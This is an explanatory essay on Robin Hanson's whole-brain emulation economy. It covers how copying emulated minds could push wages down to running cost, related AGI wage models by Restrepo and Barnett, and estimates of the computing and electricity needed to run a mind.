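# What an economy of emulated minds would produce, and how the minds would earn a living

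## What an emulation economy is and why it is called Malthusian

A whole-brain emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation economy is a hypothetical economy in which such software is cheap and does most of the work. The economist Robin Hanson has been working out its details since 1994, and his best-known conclusion is that wages would fall to roughly the cost of running an emulation. Economists call an economy with wages at that level Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population growth tends to hold most people near the bare minimum they need to live.

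### What an emulation is

To make an emulation, technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to identify its cells, the connections between them and the state each one is in. They would then run a computer model in which every modelled cell responds to its inputs as the real one would. In an essay for the magazine Extropy (1994), Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new computer. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how it works. Similarly, the makers of an emulation would need good models of cells and synapses (the junctions where cells pass signals to each other), but no theory of how thought arises from them.

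*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" more strictly than "simulation", reserving it for a model that gets the right outputs by reproducing the brain's own internal causes. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The economics does not depend on whether an emulation would feel anything, since an employer only needs it to work as the original would.

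Three properties make an emulated worker economically unusual, and the first is that it can be copied. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), the book that sets out this scenario, describes loading an existing emulation into blank hardware to create a second mind, which has the same memories and habits as the first but its own experiences from then on. A copy of a trained lawyer is also a trained lawyer, so educating one mind can produce a million trained workers. Hanson calls all the copies of one scanned human a "clan", and a copy made for one short task and then ended or retired a "spur".

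An emulation's speed is also adjustable. A "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed and experiences nearly three years in a calendar day. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. If he is right, a thousand person-years of thinking costs about the same whether a thousand ordinary-speed copies do it in a year or one kilo-em does, so an employer can choose whichever suits the job.

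The third property is storage. An operator can save the state of an emulation as a file, and Hanson thinks emulations could afford to do this at least every five minutes of their own experienced time. A worker would then lose only a few minutes of memory in an accident. A firm could also train a team once, save it, and start as many copies as it needed in a busy season.

### How far the technology has come

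A human emulation is a long way off. It would need a record of what neurons do in a living brain, a map of how they connect, and a model that uses both. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts reached about 80 percent of the brain in a larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with some 300 neurons. Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals, including that worm and the fruit fly. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the newest fly map covers 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of labour. At that rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take more than 20 million person-years, though AI tracing tools are quickly reducing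 the labour. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail is about a cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the whole.

The main barrier to brain emulation is experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Computing power is a smaller obstacle. One team has already run a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. However, the model's neurons were drastically simplified, and the team had to infer their connections from medical scans.

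Some demonstrations in 2026 looked closer to emulation than they were. In March, Eon Systems joined a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked to food, groomed itself and ate (*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, 2026). Its staff said openly that learning and hormonal changes were largely missing and that they had chosen by hand how brain signals should move the body. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-workers gave a virtual fly body the wiring of a worm, trained an artificial network to connect the two, and got highly realistic fly walking. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence of a faithful copy. When the male fly map came out and people began posting videos of "fly brains" playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives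 the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong they are, how long their signals take or how each neuron behaves electrically.

The *At a glance* summary says that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, says emulation of a human brain is "likely a few decades away". Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, gives a similar estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

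### Malthus's mechanism

A village with a fixed 100 hectares of land illustrates Malthus's argument. Suppose its harvest, in tonnes of grain a year, equals A × √(land × workers), where A is the quality of farming technique and starts at 1. With 100 workers the harvest is 100 tonnes, and a 101st would add about half a tonne. The extra output from one more unit of an input is called the input's marginal product. If landowners compete for workers, the wage settles at the marginal product of labour, because an owner who offers less loses workers to a neighbour and one who offers more loses money on the last worker hired.

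The wage bill is then 50 tonnes, so labour's factor share, the fraction of total output it receives, is one half. The other 50 tonnes go to the landowners as rent, which in economics means income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to supply it. Nobody had to make the land, and no price would create more of it, which makes it a fixed factor.

Suppose half a tonne is the subsistence wage, just enough for a worker to live and raise a replacement. The village grows when the wage is higher, because more children survive, and shrinks through hunger and disease when it is lower. Then somebody invents a better plough, which doubles A.

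| | Workers | Harvest (tonnes) | Wage (tonnes) | Total rent (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Just after it | 100 | 200 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Once population has caught up | 400 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |

The wage doubles for a while. But as the population grows on the same land, each additional worker adds less than the one before, and growth stops only when the wage is back at half a tonne. Four times as many people now live as well as their ancestors did, and the landowners collect four times the rent. With a subsistence wage of s, the population settles at land × (A ÷ 2s)², so better technique raises the population but has no lasting effect on how well people live. This result depends on the land being fixed. If the village could have doubled its fields whenever it doubled its workers, the wage would never have fallen.

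According to Hanson, most humans before industry and almost all animals ever have lived on incomes like these. Industrial economies escaped because output began to grow faster than population from about 1800, and income per head grows at roughly the difference between the two rates. Machinery and new knowledge raised output by a few percent a year while production came to depend less on land, and as families grew richer, they chose to have fewer children. World output now grows at around 3 percent a year and population at under 1 percent.

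People could still breed their way back to subsistence at present rates of economic growth, but they choose not to. In his Extropy essay, Hanson noted that the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. If all nine lived and did the same, the population would multiply four and a half times each generation, or grow between 5 and 6 percent a year. Hanson suspected that the choice to have fewer children is temporary, because over enough generations people who want large families will outnumber those who do not. That argument assumes that children reliably inherit their parents' taste for children, which the last two centuries give some reason to doubt. He also thought this effect hardly mattered in the near term, because the world changes much faster than human inheritance does.

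A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so a population of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and buyers could be found to pay for it. The biological ceiling of 5 or 6 percent on population growth would no longer apply, so there would no longer be the same reason to expect output to grow faster than population. If enough emulations, or their backers, were willing to keep making copies, competition among the copies would push wages down towards running cost, which is an emulation's version of subsistence.

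As in Malthus's village, wages fall to subsistence, but for a slightly different reason. A farmer at subsistence can go hungry after one bad harvest, while an emulation, Hanson points out, need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain and could spend its leisure in handsome virtual surroundings. It is poor in the sense that almost nothing is left of its pay after hardware, energy and cooling. Its wage would stay low even without crowded land, because anyone could add another worker for the price of running one. Factories can make more hardware, so workers and their equipment could multiply together for a long time. Land, or eventually sunlight, would limit how large the economy could get.

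### Where the idea comes from

Hanson has degrees in physics and a doctorate in social science, and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. In the 1994 essay, which called emulations "uploads", he wrote that most visions of the future are vague, but that this one had definite implications that ordinary economics could trace. He already predicted a population explosion and falling wages, and advised people to own something other than their ability to work. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, drafted in 1998 and revised in 2001, put machines that can do human jobs into a standard growth model. In that model, wages rise at first as computers make human workers more productive, then fall as computers replace them, while the economy grows at least ten times faster. *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) extended the analysis to cities, law, war and marriage.

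In the book, Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make and applies standard results from physics, engineering and social science to work out what would follow. When a result depends on an unknown number, he picks the most likely value or the one that is simplest to work with. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that nobody can usefully redesign an emulated mind beyond small tweaks, and that emulations arrive well before designed AI matches human workers. AI progress in the 2020s has made that last assumption much harder to believe.

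This makes the scenario a conditional forecast, so a reader can accept the reasoning but reject the conditions. The weakest market assumption seems to me to be that there will be little regulation, and I suspect most critics would agree.

Governments regulate labour closely, and Hanson predicted in Extropy that voters might demand a ban on uploading or copying. He argued that without worldwide agreement, a ban would only move the work to another country. In the book he grants that strong global coordination could keep wages up, but thinks it would need so much surveillance that it would be hard to manage.

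### What the work would be for

Economists separate final output from intermediate goods, which firms use up in making other goods. The flour a bakery buys is an intermediate good, and the loaf a family eats is final output. Totals such as gross domestic product leave out the flour because the price of the loaf already includes it. New buildings and machines also count as final output, and are classed as investment.

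Emulations blur the line between final output and intermediate goods. A human worker's food counts as final output, even though nobody can work without eating, because feeding people is a large part of what an economy is for. The electricity that drives a factory robot counts as an intermediate good. An emulation's electricity resembles the worker's food if the emulation buys it with its wages, and the robot's electricity if the employer pays for it, though the same mind may be doing the same job in both cases.

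If emulations earn only enough to run themselves, they spend nearly all their pay on hardware, energy and cooling. The emulations that supply these things spend their pay the same way. In the extreme case, the economy would do nothing but build and power machines that run minds. In Malthus's village, half the harvest went to landowners who did not need it to survive, and in real farming societies such income paid for palaces, churches and armies. An emulation economy would also have owners, who would hold the hardware, land, energy sources and debts that financed the copies. What the economy produced beyond its own upkeep would depend on how much was left for these owners after running costs and what they wanted to buy.

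## How copying drives wages down to the cost of running a mind

Wages in Malthus's village fell because people had more children than the land could comfortably feed. To show that wages would fall the same way for emulations, Hanson had to explain why an emulation would want another copy of itself, and how a copy with no savings could pay for its hardware. He explained both in the Extropy essay, using the example of a contract lawyer.

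### The contract lawyer

Suppose an emulated lawyer does not care whether more people like her exist, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would inherit only her skills and memories. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That would depend on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it started with, covered some minimum standard of living.

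If wages are high enough, the copy needs no starting money, because it can borrow the full price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Suppose contract lawyers earn $60,000 a year (all dollar figures here are invented). Running the copy costs $10,000 a year, of which $6,000 repays the hardware loan and $4,000 covers power and cooling. The lawyer also wants any copy of hers to have $2,000 a year for other things. The copy would then earn $48,000 a year more than the least she would accept on its behalf.

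The same calculation favours making a second copy. Each new lawyer lowers the wage a little, because clients have their most valuable legal work done first and leave the rest for later lawyers. Another copy is still worth making at $40,000 or $20,000, but copying stops when the wage reaches $12,000. Hanson allowed for the possibility that the lawyer might enjoy her copies' company or resent their competition, but such feelings only change the wage at which she stops making copies.

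Many of the original contract lawyers would lose their jobs as wages fell, even though there would be more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one woman. Wages would then fall in other trades, including trades that no emulation yet knew. If the pay in a trade exceeded a copy's minimum plus the cost of learning the work, a lender could profitably fund a copy to learn it.

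Hanson expected copying to drive wages down faster in some trades than in others. A large family of copies would think alike, which would be a handicap in creative work but might help in contract law, where a standard lawyer could build a reputation that every copy shares. Early emulations would also lack good bodies, so he thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers.

Each step is an ordinary loan for a profitable investment, so the argument assumes no unusual motives, but it does assume that lenders can collect. Hanson suggested that they could refuse credit to any emulation whose clan included a deliberate defaulter, or lend to the clan as a whole, and noted that the law would have to allow this.

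### Why a few willing people are enough

Hanson accepted that most people would refuse to make copies of themselves for a bare living. If people's values stayed fixed, he wrote, copying would stop while wages were still well above subsistence, because almost no capable emulation would think another copy worth making. But he expected values to change, because copying changes who is in the population.

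Suppose one lawyer is willing to copy herself if each copy earns at least $12,000 a year, and an equally good lawyer requires $30,000. When the wage drops below $30,000, the second stops making copies and the first continues. Eventually the first lawyer's copies fill the profession, and few or none of the second's remain. The typical lawyer now accepts $12,000, although neither lawyer has changed her mind. Hanson thought investors would speed this up by looking for the capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay a loan.

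This selection would favour the clans that earn the highest long-term return on their money, including money spent on skills or leisure, rather than the people who want least. Clans reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind, as would clans that copied themselves recklessly because they liked having copies. Rest and luxuries would survive only if they made workers more productive. Hanson also specified that these wages are per unit of work done. A clan that works twice as fast as its rivals can charge twice as much per hour and still get the job.

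The argument is strong because it requires only a small minority willing to be copied and to work for about what it costs to run a mind. Some of them must also be good at the job, or able to learn it, and there must be too many of them to agree to keep wages up. Either condition could fail with a dozen scanned people, but both are much more plausible with a thousand.

### The wage formula

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a more exact version of the result. Once factories can turn out hardware quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three terms:

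wage = running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + entry premium

The entry premium is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Copying changes the middle term most. Suppose running a lawyer still costs $10,000 a year, training one costs $500,000, and the training goes out of date after a year.

| Trained copies | Training cost per copy | Wage before any premium |
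|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $510,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.50 | $10,000.50 |

The expensive education that keeps human lawyers scarce adds fifty cents to each copy's wage when it is spread over a million copies of an emulated lawyer. In a 2008 forecast that he quoted in *Ems Like Alters?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson described a similar labour market. It resembles the software market, with millions of cheap copies of each expensively trained emulation, whose owners evict them from their hardware when the training becomes obsolete. If the training lasted only a month, each of the million copies would need to earn an extra $6 a year to cover it, and each of a hundred copies would need an extra $60,000.

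The entry premium exists because training is a sunk cost. Suppose one clan has trained its lawyer and fills every job. If a second clan spends $500,000 to train its own lawyer and offers to work for less, the first can drop its price to the $10,000 running cost, and the second never recovers its money. A sensible second clan therefore stays out unless it expects the wage to remain somewhat above running cost. With a million jobs, a clan that won half of them could recover its training in a year by earning $1 above running cost on each. With a hundred jobs, it would need an extra $10,000 on each of its fifty, so the wage would have to stay at $20,000. The prediction that wages fall close to running cost therefore applies to mass occupations, and specialists with few copies could earn a good deal more.

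Most of today's other pay differences would disappear. In a passage from his book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson argues that even the most skilled emulations can be as plentiful as any others, so employers would need to pay little extra for workers who are smarter, healthier or better looking. If lawyers then cost about as much as janitors, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

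### How close to running cost?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects competition to bring almost all wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. He expects this by the time technicians have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to an emulated mind.

The estimate depends on enough variety among minds that several clans are nearly as good as the best one at any job. If each tweak works on each mind, 1,000 people and 1,000 tweaks make a million kinds of worker, even without combining tweaks. The estimate also requires, as Hanson states in the passage Caplan reproduced, that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other.

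In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new text for the paperback posted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson later estimated how far ahead the best clan would be. A clan that competes as hard as possible can still charge for its lead over the runner-up, because an employer who turns it away gets the runner-up instead. Hanson assumed that talent follows a bell curve and that employers can choose from 10 billion people. The best of them is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean and about 0.147 of a standard deviation ahead of the second best. Using the spread of wages in today's economy to convert these gaps into productivity, he estimated that the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over three percent more productive than the second best.

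With 1,000 scanned people to choose from, the same distribution puts the best about seven percent ahead of the second-best. That is far less than a factor of four, so differences in talent cannot explain why the book's estimate is so loose. The estimate presumably allows for jobs with few copies, reluctant candidates and clans that cooperate a little. Hanson's bell curve may also understate the gaps, since he says most abilities have more extreme cases than a bell curve predicts. A reader of the post objected that the best worker's advantage over the median grows enormously with the difficulty of the job. That is true, but the wage depends on the gap between the best and second-best workers, so the objection matters only if that gap grows too.

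A factor of four is a wide range for predicting what the economy would produce. At four times running cost, a mind could spend three quarters of its wage on things other than staying in existence. When a reviewer of the book asked whether Hanson meant wages 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence, Hanson replied that he should have been clearer and guessed that 10 percent is typical, with variation between individuals. At 10 percent, only about an eleventh of the wage is left over.

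### Clans that ration their own copies

A clan whose members refuse to undercut one another could in principle keep its wage up, as a monopolist keeps up a price. Hanson accepts this. In the Extropy essay he already expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of training. Competition from the next-best clan limits what they can charge.

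*Boost For Being Best* expresses that limit as leisure. If the best clan takes its three percent as time off, each member gets about 20 extra minutes a day. If the best two clans agree on wages and compete only against the third, members of the best get about 30 minutes and members of the second about 10. Hanson also tried a more generous assumption, based on the five richest people on Earth, each of whom has been about 10 percent richer than the next. A 10 percent lead would give each member about an hour off a day. A larger premium would require more clans to join the agreement, and each would be tempted to break it, because it could take all the others' jobs by cutting its price slightly.

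A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post raised the opposite objection, that even the three percent would vanish. Whenever hardware comes free, its owner rents it to the highest bidder. If a worker earns more than her hardware costs, an idle copy of her would gladly take the job for a cent less, because otherwise it would not run at all. A clan rule against undercutting would not help, since a single defector could found a new clan of defectors. The commenter added that contracts don't enforce themselves, and that it is hard to make a threat worse than death.

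Hanson replied that the clan pays for a copy's training and marketing in exchange for a fraction of its wages, under an enforced contract, so the copy is not free to accept a job at bare subsistence. Clans that fail to enforce these contracts go bankrupt, leaving the clans that succeed. This is a good reason to think clans would try to enforce them, but it does not explain how they would do so, particularly against a stolen or runaway copy. Still, if no clan could, nobody would recover the money spent on training, and much of the training would not happen. Software publishers face a similar problem and stay in business despite a fair amount of piracy.

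### Owners of a scarce mind

Someone other than the clan could collect the rents. A reader of *Ems Like Alters?* pointed out that rents went to landowners in Malthus's world because land was the limiting factor, and suggested that in an emulation economy the limiting factor would be the "blueprint", the scanned and trained mind itself. Whoever owned the rights to the best blueprint would then receive the rents.

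Hanson's calculation of the gap between the best and second-best designs is the natural answer to this, since a design is worth only what it adds over the next best. But a small margin on each copy can add up to a great deal of money. In the lawyer example, three percent of running cost is $300 a year, so an owner who collected it on a billion copies would receive $300 billion a year, while the workers' wages remained close to subsistence.

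In a 2013 Econlib post answering his own doctoral exam question, Caplan considered a stronger case, in which an inventor holds a patent on an artificial worker that costs nothing to run. When the patent expires, the price of labour falls to zero, total output soars, and the owners of land, capital and other assets receive all of it. People with only their labour to sell would starve without charity or redistribution. A commenter noted that the price of labour might fall before the patent expired, because a patent holder who also ran businesses would staff them as though the workers were free.

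Hanson also expects some emulations to be "open source", free for anyone to copy and willing to do any task. If one of them were a competent lawyer, other clans of lawyers could charge no more than her running cost plus the value of whatever they did better. Theft would have a similar effect. Hanson warned in 1994 that a single stolen copy of an emulation might lead to millions of illicit ones.

### Minimum wages and limits on copying

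Hanson told io9 that minimum wage laws could force wages up, but he expected them to put the places that passed them at a disadvantage in a very competitive world. The further the legal minimum rose above the market wage, the harder businesses would try to evade it by running hidden copies, and stopping them might take draconian enforcement.

Inspectors enforcing a minimum wage could meter the hardware, power and cooling that a hidden copy needs, but the readings would not show whether a machine was running an undeclared emulation or a weather forecast. Legislators would also have to decide whether the minimum applied to clock hours or experienced hours. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed does a thousand hours of work in each clock hour, so a minimum per clock hour would have little effect on its pay. A minimum per experienced hour would require the state to know how fast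 every mind was running.

A limit on the number of copies would affect wages more directly, because it would stop the process in the lawyer's story partway. Hanson's objections to a ban, that it would move the work abroad or require worldwide surveillance, also apply to a limit. He wrote in the Extropy essay that even under a world government, people might use encryption to copy themselves covertly. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax emulations and their copies and give the proceeds to those who lost out. In a footnote he conceded that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

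All of these replies assume that places which restrict copying will lose out to places which do not. Hanson told io9 that if most governments are cautious about the first emulations, the new economy will grow up in the few places that welcome them, and those places will soon dominate the world. That is plausible if the new economy grows very quickly, but less so if cautious governments control the few hardware suppliers or act before the permissive places have grown.

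### Pay tied to the price of computing

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reached a related result for any technology that lets computers do all economically valuable work. His model does not require minds that copy themselves or clans that compete. In it, each kind of work takes a certain amount of computing to do without a human. Computing is finite at any moment, so using it for one job means giving up what it could have produced in another.

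Suppose a woman can work as a bookkeeper or a plumber. Replacing an hour of her bookkeeping would take 1 unit of computing, and replacing an hour of her plumbing would take 8. Each unit of computing can produce $3 of output elsewhere. She does best as a plumber, where she saves the most computing, and her wage is 8 × $3 = $24 an hour. An employer would not pay more, because a machine would then be cheaper, and competition between employers keeps them from paying less. In general, Restrepo found that a worker's wage tends to the price of computing multiplied by the amount needed to replace the worker in whichever job would take the most computing.

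Humans might keep some work for good. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality and crafts as possible examples. Wages for this work would still be capped, because if they rose above the cost of the computing that could do it, somebody would automate it.

For emulations, this amounts to Hanson's formula without the training and the premium, if emulation is the cheapest way to do the work. If a designed AI could do the lawyer's job with a tenth of the computing, her wage would fall to a tenth of her running cost, and nobody would run her. Hanson assumes that emulations arrive well before capable designed AI, so in his scenario copying pushes wages down, but the lack of a cheaper competitor keeps them from falling further.

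Restrepo is more optimistic than Hanson about the level of wages. He proves that total wages never fall below what they were before the technology arrived. A group of workers could always separate from the rest of the economy and go on producing in the old way. In a competitive economy no such rearrangement can raise total output, so the group must already earn at least as much as it would by separating. Some workers can still end up worse off, because people with a scarce skill lose their wage premium when computers take over the last task that only they could do.

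Restrepo and Hanson differ on wages because they treat the price of computing differently. Restrepo takes the amount of computing at each date as given. In his long run, output grows in proportion to computing, so each unit of computing keeps the same value and the wage stays constant. Hanson expects wages to track the falling cost of making hardware. In *Variations*, a late chapter of *The Age of Em*, he has subsistence and median wages falling throughout the era. If Hanson is right, a human competing with emulations would face a shrinking wage.

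### Scarce machinery and scarce land

Restrepo's guarantee holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He acknowledges that if production also needs other finite resources, the workers behind the wall would have to compete for them with everyone outside. Matthew Barnett's essay for the research group Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), starts from those other inputs. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace human workers in every task, which would include good enough emulations.

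In the short run, his scarce input is physical capital such as railways and factories. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. The square-root formula for the village harvest applies here, with machinery in place of land. If the workforce grows a hundredfold while the stock of machinery grows fourfold, the wage falls to √(4 ÷ 100), or a fifth, of what it was. Better technology would have to make the whole economy five times as productive to restore the old wage.

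Barnett thinks that might happen for a while, because AGI would also speed up invention and help build the railways, but he does not think it can last. If productivity grew one percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When invention slows, land and energy remain scarce, and wages fall as they did in the village.

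How far wages fall depends on whose subsistence needs set the minimum. In the village, they were human needs. For emulations, the minimum is the running cost, because nobody would keep paying for a copy that could not cover it. If an emulation can live on less than a human can, wages can settle at a level that sustains the emulation but starves the human. Barnett adds that land that could grow food could also hold computers, so food might become more expensive as wages fell.

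Economists often answer such worries with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even if one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle, which implies that humans would still have work to do but doesn't guarantee that their pay would buy enough to eat.

He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He says these are guesses, and he would have made them higher if he didn't think technical progress might keep raising the value of human work. He also allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with a person. His odds are only about wages, and he expects that many people could live comfortably on investments, government support or charity.

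## What it costs to run a mind, and how much of that is energy

If competition pushes wages down to the cost of running an emulation, that cost determines how well emulations live and which humans can still compete with them. Nobody knows the cost, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. But machinery and energy have market prices, and a short formula shows how the total cost would divide between them as technology improves.

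### What an emulation has to buy

An emulation needs processors to work out what each neuron does next, memory to hold the state of every neuron and synapse, and a network to carry signals between chips. It also needs floor space, electricity, cooling equipment, and replacements for parts that fail. AI companies already pay for all of this in their data centres, so their costs give a rough idea of how an emulation's costs would divide among these items.

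According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to land, buildings, power equipment and cooling. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports the brokerage Bernstein's estimate that electricity for a gigawatt site costs about $1.3 billion a year, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Bernstein treats staff costs as negligible.

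If the computing hardware lasts five years and everything else lasts fifteen, the yearly bill, ignoring interest, is $6 billion for hardware, $0.9 billion for buildings and equipment and $1.3 billion for electricity. The total of $8.2 billion is close to the $8.5 billion ($8.5 million per megawatt) that Epoch AI calculated in a separate model of a gigawatt data centre. Electricity is about 16 percent of the total. Counting all the buildings and equipment as energy costs raises the share only to 27 percent, so most of the money at present goes on computing hardware.

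### How much computing a brain needs

Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith investigated for the funder Open Philanthropy how many of these operations a second would be enough to match the brain at any mental task.

Carlsmith's main method starts from the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thought this range would probably also cover learning and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than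 not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gives different estimates. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10^16 to 10^20. An older estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, suggests 10^12 to 10^15. Carlsmith gave both less weight than his count of signals, partly because the retina is an unusual part of the nervous system.

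All these figures are for matching the brain's abilities by any method, and a faithful emulation may need more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose estimates for a human emulation range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second.

The range is so wide because neurons can be modelled at different levels of detail. The simplest common model treats a neuron as a leaky container that fires when it fills up, and takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to around 10^15 operations a second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, can take over a thousand operations per millisecond. Splitting each neuron into five compartments and modelling each one this way brings the total to about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, and some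 researchers think a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

Simulating synapses can take even more computation than simulating neurons, depending on how programmers handle them. Many simulators update every synapse each tenth of a millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived. With 10^14 synapses, that means 10^18 updates a second. Updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it would take between 10^13 and 10^14 updates a second at Carlsmith's firing rates, at least ten thousand times fewer.

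*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, though in a very simplified form. It ran 86 billion container-style neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The synapses could not learn, and the team inferred the wiring from brain scans. The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, about 1 percent of the processors' theoretical maximum. Much of the work in a brain simulation is fetching scattered data from memory and sending tiny messages between machines, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle.

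### The price of one mind on 2026 hardware

An emulation running at 10^15 operations a second would need about the arithmetic capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022. Chips of that generation rented for a median of $1.60 an hour, or about $14,000 a year, in November 2026, according to Ekrem Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The research firm SemiAnalysis listed the H100 itself at $2.00 to $2.82 an hour in March 2026, or $17,500 to $24,700 a year. Buying the hardware would cost roughly as much as a year's rent, since Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the price of one brain's worth of computing at about $15,000.

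Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The emulation would therefore draw 1,750 watts, nearly ninety times as much as a human brain. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2,300 a year, or 16 percent of the $14,000 rent. The other $11,700 pays for the chip, memory, network, building and the owner's profit.

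| Operations a second | H100 chips | Electricity a year | Everything else | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | $23 | $117 | $140 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $2,300 | $11,700 | $14,000 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $230,000 | $1.2 million | $1.4 million |
| 10^21 | 1,000,000 | $2.3 billion | $11.7 billion | $14 billion |

The contract lawyer who earned $60,000 a year made about $30 an hour. An emulation pays rent on its chip around the clock, and Hanson suggests that emulations might work 12 hours of each day they experience, so the chip would cost $3.20 per hour worked, about a ninth of the lawyer's wage. The emulation would stay cheaper than the lawyer if it needed up to roughly 10^16 operations a second. At 10^17, an hour of its work would cost $320, and clients would hire the human. Hanson thinks spurs could cut costs by a factor of two or three, though they give up the chance to learn from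 the work.

The $14,000 covers the arithmetic but hardly any memory. The lowest storage estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is about 600 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so holding one mind would take some 7,500 of these chips. That would cost more than $100 million a year and leave most of their arithmetic units idle. A sensible builder would attach cheaper memory to far fewer processors. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown only 1.6 times every two years.

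Feng and colleagues met the same obstacle, since their whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit. They also developed a way to avoid storing synapses, by having the program regenerate each one from a random-number seed whenever a signal needs it. This works because the model's synapses were generated at random. A real person's synapses hold memories and skills that no seed could regenerate, so an emulation would have to store them.

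Electricity for such a machine would also cost far more than $2,300. LineShine, which headed the June 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers, drew 42 megawatts in the list's benchmark. If the brain model drew power at the same rate per node, it would use about $45 million of electricity a year. The $14,000 figure is probably much too low for an emulation built soon.

The other costs would fall over time, lowering the price. Bernstein estimates that the foundry that makes the main chips receives only 2.5 to 3 percent of the cost of building a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Much of the rest of the hardware price must be design work and profit, both of which would shrink if emulated engineers were cheap and many factories competed. Recently, though, Sarı's median rent for the H100's generation rose from $1.35 to $1.60 in the two years to November 2026. If factories could meet demand,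 rents would fall back towards the cost of making the hardware, and electricity would be a larger share of the bill.

### Why a slow mind is a cheap mind

An emulation needs a fixed number of operations for each second it experiences. A mind running at a tenth of human speed needs a tenth as many per calendar second, so ten such minds can take turns on a chip that could run one at human speed. A mind running at ten times human speed can spread its neurons over ten of these chips. Hanson's claim that cost is proportional to speed follows, provided the work divides well among processors.

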